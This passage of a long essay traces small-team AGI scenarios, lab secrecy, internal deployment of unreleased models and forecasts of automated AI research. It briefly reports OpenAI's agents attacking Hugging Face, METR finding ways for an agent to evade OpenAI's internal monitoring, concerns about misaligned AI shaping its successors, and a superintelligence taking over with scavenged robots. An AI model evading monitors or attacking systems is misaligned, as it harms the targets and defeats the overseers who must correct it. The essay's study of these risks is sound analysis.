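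This argument doesn't depend on a small team building AGI, because it applies equally to a race between large companies. But it assumes that the leader would spend its extra months on safety, and secrecy would also protect the lead of a careless project.

### OpenAI's retreat from publishing

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, Sutskever privately described the limits of this promise to Musk and the other founders. He warned of a hard takeoff, and argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had an overwhelming amount of hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said that everyone should share in the benefits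 but that OpenAI didn't have to share the science, and Musk agreed.

Sutskever replaced the lone programmer in the argument with someone who has a great many computers, so his version fits the later history of AI better than MIRI's. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI therefore had a self-interested reason for openness as well as for secrecy. It was more candid in its 2018 public charter than in its 2015 announcement, and said there that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

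The first test was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two master's students at Brown University had built and released their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

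The students showed that secrecy causes only a short delay when the hardware is cheap and the method is public. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model still looks like a real safety measure. The company had no product to protect, and it named the harms it feared, watched for them, and released the model when they didn't appear.

In 2020 OpenAI again published the size of its new model, GPT-3, and the amount of text it had learned from, but this time it kept the model on its own computers and charged for access. In March 2023 its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change.

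One can separate the two reasons by asking who the secrecy affects. A criminal who learned the size of GPT-4 could not have trained a copy, but a company with thousands of chips would have found the figure useful. Fear of misuse is also no reason to hide such details from a regulator that can keep them confidential. By both tests, OpenAI seems to have had commercial reasons for much of what it withheld in 2023.

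A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can argue that keeping its lead is a safety measure, as in Bostrom's race. That might be true, but outsiders can't check it, because the company would withhold the same details if it only wanted to make money.

Secrecy has also affected what OpenAI's researchers study. A former employee told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. By this account, most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and the possibility of a refusal discouraged people from starting some projects. Researchers at MIRI, by contrast, had felt freer because they didn't have to publish.

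Keeping methods secret has more often kept the leading developers ahead for months than for years. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, and hid its full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a description of its method.

### Models that stay inside

By late 2026 the leading developers were withholding whole models as well as methods. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. In December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Two days later, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional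 Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

In Bostrom's terms, the companies were open about capabilities and closed about the science behind them. The announcements gave outsiders some warning of what was coming, which counts against the scenario's sixth claim. Each company also learned from them how far ahead its rivals were, which makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. But the companies chose what to announce, and a model's skill at breaking into computers may not be good publicity in the way a proof is.

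An unreleased model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues), about the use of advanced AI inside the companies that develop it. They found almost no governance aimed at this internal deployment, although the most capable systems would be at work there first. Stix and colleagues were most concerned about two dangers:

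- A company might put a misaligned AI to work on its own research, where it could influence the systems that came after it.
- A company might use AI to gain enormous power before the public or the government noticed.

They pointed out that regulation in other industries, such as pathogen research, covers dangerous things before anyone sells them. They recommended that companies test internal models for scheming, limit who and what can use them, set up an oversight board, share key information with selected outsiders, and plan with governments for emergencies.

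OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer misusing them, which made the case for such rules much stronger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring with a researcher from Redwood Research, and they found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. METR published the findings in October, and OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

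### How a company differs from a basement

METR could do this because OpenAI gave it access. MIRI's secret programme had about 20 researchers, and outsiders could put little pressure on it except by refusing to donate. Keeping a secret is harder in a company with thousands of employees.

More people know the secrets. Employees leave for rivals and take ideas with them, as Hanson argued in 2008, and some talk to journalists or regulators. A company can try to buy their silence. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

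Outsiders can detect a large training run from its chips and electricity use, but they can't tell from these what the resulting model can do. Even Safe Superintelligence, which says almost nothing about its research, could not hide that it had raised billions of dollars.

Finally, outsiders can demand reports. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The quality of such reports depends on how much the company reveals. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models was low. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

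## 2022 to 2026: new bets on small teams and undiscovered methods

A few people still expected a small team to build AGI after AI had become an industry of giant companies. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the idea. Its subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", is the phrase Yudkowsky used in the 2011 debate. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work on AI safety, expects a small group to build superintelligence with an undiscovered method, on very little hardware and with almost no warning. He therefore accepts all six claims of the small-team scenario, but he rejects the build-it-first plan. He thinks people who try to invent the new method are adding to the danger, however much they care about safety, and he hopes they fail until someone knows how to make the result safe.

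### The cortex as proof

Byrnes doesn't count today's language models as AGI, because they can't found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks they never will be able to, whatever further training or software their developers add. Since people can do it, he reasons that some learning method must make it possible, and he looks for that method in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

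The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks nearly all of it runs the same learning method and starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks evolution had little time to change those instructions after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have not yet found.

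The brain proves that some physical system can learn this way, but it is weaker evidence that the method is simple or very different from what laboratories already use. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that several rival network designs now do about as well as the transformer but no better, which suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the whole approach might have this limit, as Byrnes would expect. Nobody understands the cortex well enough to settle this.

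### Ten chips and a few weeks

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects researchers to use around ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, ten chips would need about two months, so his estimate of a couple of weeks implies a method that needs even less compute. Even so, renting ten chips for two months at $2 an hour each would cost less than $30,000.

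A run of that size is 500 times below the European Union's threshold for regulation and 5,000 times below California's. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligence once they knew the method, and he sees little benefit in governments knowing where the large data centres are. He thinks the dangerous work consists of researchers testing toy models and publishing what they find, and he considers a law against that too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models help these researchers, who can present their own work as the safer alternative. (He does list a few measures as slightly helpful. One is a government assurance that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, much like the exemption Amodei asked for in September 2026.)

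### From unimpressive to superintelligent

Byrnes estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of work separate an AI that first looks relevant to AGI from a superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, the longest he expects this stage to last. At the low end, a single training run might pass both points in the same week. He says the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast based on language models, implies millions of person-years for the same stage.

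His reasoning starts from how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human text, but he thinks imitation takes it only about as far as existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the hard work would therefore come before the system could do anything that a language model couldn't. After that, its builders could add neurons, run it faster and make more copies. If they got stuck, they could draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers whose details would then make sense.

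This version of the scenario doesn't need recursive self-improvement. Byrnes argues that an AI that can do excellent AI research already has the general ability that makes it dangerous. He therefore avoids Karnofsky's 2011 objection that a program too weak to count as AGI could hardly improve its own general intelligence.

He doesn't expect the developers to release a product first, because engineers who could prepare the system for customers would do better to spend their time improving it. Safety researchers would have to be ready while the method still looked like an obscure specialty. He guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says nobody knows.

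### Would a small team get there first?

Companies have spent billions on AI without finding such a method, and Byrnes admits that late breakthroughs of this kind are rare. But he points out that some simple ideas took a long time, such as wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which cleared up decades of confusion. To readers who would call the new method just another kind of machine learning, he answers that methods can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same compute. Others expect language models to discover the method. He doubts this, but says the danger that followed would be nearly the same if they did.

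Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the comments that he expected a poor version of the method to come first. Developers could combine it with language models and run it on their largest clusters, and he thought this would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to find. Greenblatt said a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took many years of research.

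Whether a small team could afford the first working version depends on how inefficient it is. One commenter put a human lifetime of thinking at about 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. A first version that needed ten times as much computation would cost $2 million, about what Yudkowsky expected to pay for his final run. Greenblatt suggested a starting point roughly a thousand times less efficient than the brain, which would take 3 × 10^26 operations and cost $200 million. That is less computation than xAI used for Grok 4. The leading companies could therefore already afford a very wasteful version of the brain's method if they knew what it was, but a small team would have to wait until someone had made it cheaper.

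Another reader argued that because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's method might combine, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found only some of them would have a mediocre AGI and a lot of work left. Someone else compared the problem to copying a finished steam engine piece by piece, where nothing may work until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that an AI without the essential parts wouldn't look impressive either, so the work on those parts would come before his 30 person-years began. That defends his estimate but makes it very hard to test, because slow progress can always be attributed to the earlier stage.

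Greenblatt gave a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 leading chips would take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He thought the huge investment in AI was evidence against this scenario by a factor of about two to one, enough to lower a 50% estimate to about 33%. He thought sudden jumps in general were more likely, and gave a 10% chance that one would equal at least two years of ordinary progress before AI could fully automate AI research.

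Even a superintelligence in a basement might not be able to take over quickly. One reader argued that, without advanced nanotechnology, it would still depend on power stations and long supply chains that need people. In reply, Byrnes described an AI that has one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, and scavenges more of each. The reader agreed that this AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. In the January 2000 plan, by contrast, a superintelligence would control events within days or weeks.

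### What the Riemann hypothesis shows

Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved despite a large reward. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, carried a $1 million prize. He wrote that companies might have spent billions on it for a decade without solving it, and that the proof might still be elegant.

Within a year and a half, a company's AI had proved the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove it that summer, but improved a long-standing result about how many of the relevant numbers obey it. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician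 Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in a language that lets a computer check every step. A 76,000-line version followed five days later.

The proof shows that two of Byrnes's predictions were wrong, at least in mathematics. He expected the abilities of language models to level off around existing human knowledge, and he expected the models to remain research aids comparable to a search engine or a code editor. Alpöge guided the work, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

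Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check a proof as reliably as it can score a game of Go. Nobody can check a business plan that way, and no AI is known to have passed Byrnes's test of building a billion-dollar company alone.

The proof gives mixed evidence about an undiscovered learning method. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years, and it went from apparently stuck to solved in about three months, so decades of failure to understand the cortex don't show that a breakthrough is far off. But the proof came from a company with enormous computers. If a better learning method exists, companies like that now have some of the best tools for finding it, and they already own the chips to run a crude version of it.

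The method may be harder to discover than the proof, because mathematicians could state exactly what they wanted to prove, while nobody can write down what the brain's method has to be. Researchers can judge a candidate only by training it.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever has bet on a small team and new ideas, but not on modest hardware. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with his OpenAI colleague Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner 2024). The company promised that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before that. Its plan is close to the Singularity Institute's September 2000 plan for a private team.

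*Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises what Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the field in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought more data and compute would still help but doubted that they could repeat the fundamental leaps of the past decade, and he saw AI returning to research. One basic problem, he said, was that models generalise far less well than people. In 2017 he had told OpenAI's founders that researchers would find the missing ideas once they had enough hardware, but by 2025 he thought ideas were scarce again.

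SSI still needed a very large computer. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia that would raise its compute tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the statement from NVIDIA (2026). Levy said that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked [extremely skilled] team operates a big computer," as quoted by Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

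Nvidia also invested in SSI. The companies didn't disclose the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put it at $5 billion. With earlier rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion, SSI had raised about $8 billion for roughly 50 employees, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), which works out to about $160 million per employee.

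SSI is therefore only limited evidence for the claim about team size. A few dozen people may be enough to develop the idea, but they depend on investors, a chip supplier and data centres. FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's computing in 2028 is 0.25 gigawatts, about six times the power needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. SSI could not hide hardware on that scale, though it could still hide its method. Buying a large computer before showing anyone a result also fits Greenblatt's expectation that a new method would first run at large scale.

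Nobody outside SSI can tell yet whether the idea works. Gavin Baker, whose fund invests in SSI, said it would launch its first model in August 2026. Later that month Martin Casado, a partner at another of its investors, said he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release, but didn't name it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated speculation that SSI's model could update its own parameters while reading a document. By 25 November SSI had released no model, product or paper, and FutureSearch had cut its estimated chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 from 38% to 3%. It gave a 40% chance that the company would show nothing through 2028.

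Nvidia says it invested in SSI after getting rare access to the research. This is some evidence in SSI's favour, though Globes thought Nvidia would probably get its money back through SSI's purchases of its processors. SSI has softened its original promise of no early releases. According to FutureSearch, Sutskever told Patel that even going straight for superintelligence would involve gradual release. Gradual release would give outsiders some warning and SSI a chance to learn from mistakes before the final system.

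Gross didn't stay for the result. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, SSI refused, and Gross left to join Meta's own superintelligence laboratory.

### Carmack's code and Conjecture's limits

John Carmack, the programmer known for the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, said in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, and that even one person could conceivably write it. He thought perhaps six or fewer important insights were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. That August his company, Keen Technologies, announced a $20 million funding round led by Gross and the investor Nat Friedman.

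Carmack may be right about the length of the code, but we couldn't infer much from that about who can build AGI. One person can already write the core of a language model in a few hundred lines. The expensive parts are the data, the experiments and the computers that run the code for months. Carmack also didn't expect a fast takeoff, which was what made the small-team scenario so alarming. In 2025 he showed a robot that watched a screen and played Atari games with a real joystick. The project tests whether a program can learn from the physical world in real time, which is a sensible research question but a long way from AGI.

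Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and others founded in 2022, feared that developers were producing powerful systems whose abilities they couldn't predict. In February 2023 Leahy and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation", a system that would solve problems in steps like those of human reasoning. Its builders would use as few opaque parts as possible and would know in advance what the system couldn't do. It would fail in ways people recognise, and its owners could use it for difficult work without having to trust a system far more intelligent than themselves.

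Under the proposal, a group that cares about safety would still build a very capable AI, as in the build-it-first plan. But Conjecture didn't want that AI to take off, so somebody else would have to hold back careless rivals. Leahy has also campaigned for governments to restrict the development of superintelligence.

### Small groups with borrowed models

Another kind of small team has emerged, one that doesn't build its own leading model. In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem implies that, for most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider, the startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run.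 A proof-checking program certified it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

The system ran on a model that Anthropic hadn't released to the public, so the startup benefited from Anthropic's chips, data and engineers without paying for all of them itself. This makes it more plausible that a few people are enough to make discoveries than it was in 2020, when a small group would have had to do most of the thinking itself.

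It gives much less support to the claim that one small project can pull ahead of the world. Anthropic had the same model and could raise the price, cut off access or run far more copies on the same problem. It could also refuse a dangerous request, and could detect one if its monitoring was good enough. Yudkowsky's basement programmers had no supplier that could do any of this.

A group could avoid the supplier by using an open-weight model, though that model would be several months behind the best. The group might use it to look for the kind of learning method Byrnes describes. If he is right about the hardware, the group could then test each candidate on a few rented chips, and nobody who tracks large training runs would notice.

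## 2023 to 2026: automated AI research brings the self-improvement loop back

Small groups can use AI to look for better learning methods, but the companies with the largest computers are much better placed to apply what it finds. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions an early example, in which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models, found algorithms that cut the time needed to train such models by 1%. A model trained with those savings can help find more, which is a weak form of the loop that Yudkowsky designed for a seed AI.

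A seed AI would have rewritten its own source code. Most of a language model's ability lies in billions of parameters that training sets, and nobody knows how to write better ones by hand. AI therefore helps to build its successor, in rounds that go roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose a problem, such as finding better training data.
2. AI agents write the code for an experiment and run it on small models.
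3. The researchers, with help from the agents, decide which results are worth testing at a larger scale.
4. The company uses the methods that worked in its next large training run.
5. The new model joins the research and can do more of it than the old one.

| | Seed AI, as planned around 2000 | AI research at a leading company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | One program's code and architecture | The methods, data and software for training the next model |
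| Who does the work | A few programmers, then the program itself | Thousands of employees and large numbers of AI agents |
| Length of a round | Hours or less by the end | Days for a small experiment, months for a large training run |
| Hardware | A machine that a small organisation could buy or rent | Data centres with tens of thousands of chips or more |
| Who can see it | The team | Employees and invited evaluators (outsiders can see the data centres) |

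The length of each round of self-improvement makes a takeoff within a day much harder to imagine. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a page of posts on LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A company can apply some improvements, such as a faster way of running a model, to a model it already has, but it has to train a new one to get the full benefit of the others.

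Yudkowsky's 2001 list of stages includes one in which AI does a significant share of the work but people still make nearly all the creative progress. That is a fair description of the leading companies in late 2026. People still disagree about what happens after that stage.

### The research multiplier in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known story about the later stages. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Training OpenBrain's model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 operations, about eight times as many as Grok 4 took. The story moves from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence within 2027.

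*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a research multiplier to describe how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. The multiplier compares two copies of the leading project, one that uses AI in its research and one that doesn't, assuming neither gets much more compute for training. If the project without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

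Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the first "superhuman coder" to speed up coding about a hundredfold but research only fivefold, because someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret them. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it a hundred times faster only about halves the length of the project. They thought faster coding would help more than this example suggests, partly because a company could use its chips to test its best ideas instead of running whichever code was ready.

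For each milestone, they also guessed how long people would need to reach the next one without AI's help and without more hardware:

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher (matches the best human researchers, but faster and in many copies) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (far better than any human researcher) | 250 | 95 years |
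| Superintelligence (far better than people at every cognitive task) | 2,000 | |

The 19 years of human research in the second row would shrink to about nine months at a multiplier of 25, and to four weeks at 250. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during this stage, and Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that the stage would take about four months. The three gaps add up to 118 years of human research, which AI completes in about a year in their forecast.

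The forecast's precision is misleading, as the forecasters made clear. Even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% range for when superintelligence would arrive ran from June 2027 to after 2100. The multiplier of 25 relied mostly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast depended substantially on intuition. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it shows which guesses a critic of the forecast has to reject.

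### How the forecast moved

Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, and his co-authors' medians were later. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the text, described the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as perhaps 80th-percentile fast. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change".

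Progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were being met at about 65% of the expected pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They had also begun to forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

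By August, that median was November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The August update includes a calculation that shows why such dates move so much. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. An automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast. Subtracting their normal speed of 1 leaves gains of 1 and 19. If the gain doubles every five months, going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gave a date of May 2028.

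But the starting point is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees had estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, while a METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives 13 months if the starting speed-up is four times, and 44 months if it is 1.04.

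### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

*AI 2027* assumes that research keeps accelerating. Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what it would take for this to happen without new chips in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They called such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

Their simplest example has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. Each later doubling of efficiency takes more papers. If the second takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second takes only three papers and each later one needs 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over a month and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months.

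Whether the self-improvement loop accelerates depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the number of automated researchers grows. Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. They also count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

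To double efficiency once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do that work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. The table shows what happens on either side of 1, assuming the first doubling takes a month:

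| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency after six months | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 16 times | 64 times |
| 1 | 1 | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 512 times | no finite answer (infinitely many doublings fit into about nine months) |

The infinity shows that the formula has stopped applying. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches physical limits, because a given set of chips can run only a limited number of different programs. Even in the row for 0.8, where *r* is too low to set off an explosion, software becomes 64 times as efficient in a year.

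This is close to the model that Shulman proposed in 2008, with AIs in place of emulated engineers. The threshold *r* = 1 separates fizzling from explosion, much as a multiplication factor of 1 did in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. The advantage of *r* is that researchers can try to estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the total research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson thought it did for recent AI, *r* is above 1 as long as the total research effort takes more than six months to double.

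Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* was probably above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The historical figures for *r* may also be too high for a fixed stock of chips, because researchers found their past improvements while their compute was growing enormously. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain from new methods appears only with a lot of compute. If that continues to hold, *r* with a fixed stock could be well below those figures.

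### The shortage of compute for experiments

The calculation above assumes that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as much research. They might not if they have to share the same chips for their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tested how far researchers can replace chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose researchers and chips initially contribute equally, and a company then gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. If *σ* is 2, research goes about 30 times as fast. If *σ* is 0.5, it goes slightly less than twice as fast, and even an infinite number of researchers could only double it. With *σ* below 1, an explosion could happen only if progress made further progress easier, so that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

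They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this means staff and chips can easily replace each other, with a *σ* of 2.58.

Their other calculation led to the opposite conclusion. Useful experiments may need to grow along with the largest models, and experiments close to the size of a leading model became more expensive relative to staff, even though each operation became cheaper. The calculation gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

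Neither result is strong evidence. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training. They assumed the same ratio for every company and year, which implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warned that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The study is most useful for showing that the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be.

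Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if experiments can stay the same size. It fails in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where experiments have to match the level of the leading model, because the same improvements raise that level too.

The main question is therefore whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments. Scaling laws let them predict how a known method will perform at a larger size, which supports Eth and Davidson's argument. But the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, so researchers testing a new method on a small scale can easily underrate it. AIs that were better than people at choosing and interpreting small experiments would ease the problem, though nobody knows by how much.

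Things other than experiments could also be the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labour, the chips that run the AI researchers, and the chips that train the next model as separate possibilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that running more copies of an AI doesn't help with a task that no copy can do. So even if AI becomes more efficient, people can remain the bottleneck until it can do the rest of their work.

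### Why judgment may be harder to automate than coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland divided AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They expected AI to get good at carrying them out before it got good at choosing them, because it has plenty of code to learn from and tests can show whether new code works. Nobody has an equally simple test of whether research contributes substantially to the field.

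Their forecast therefore has a separate step from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be about as good at research. They gave a 55% chance that it would need new training tasks, such as predicting the results of experiments, and a 30% chance that there would be a scientific obstacle that might take new methods to overcome.

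Karnofsky objected in 2011 that a weak AI would have no way to tell whether a change had made it better at thinking in general. His objection applies little to coding, where tests supply a score, but much more to deciding which research is worth doing. A company may get around this problem by giving AI many narrow scores to improve and letting people choose among them.

### Has progress sped up?

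The most detailed measurement comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, using interviews and internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

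METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

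Bot Mutiny reported that METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison could understate its progress.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the private version of the same document that the factor might plausibly exceed 2, and METR calculated from that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section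 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speedup may have a simpler cause, which is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* linked this to the arrival of reasoning models, and AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025.

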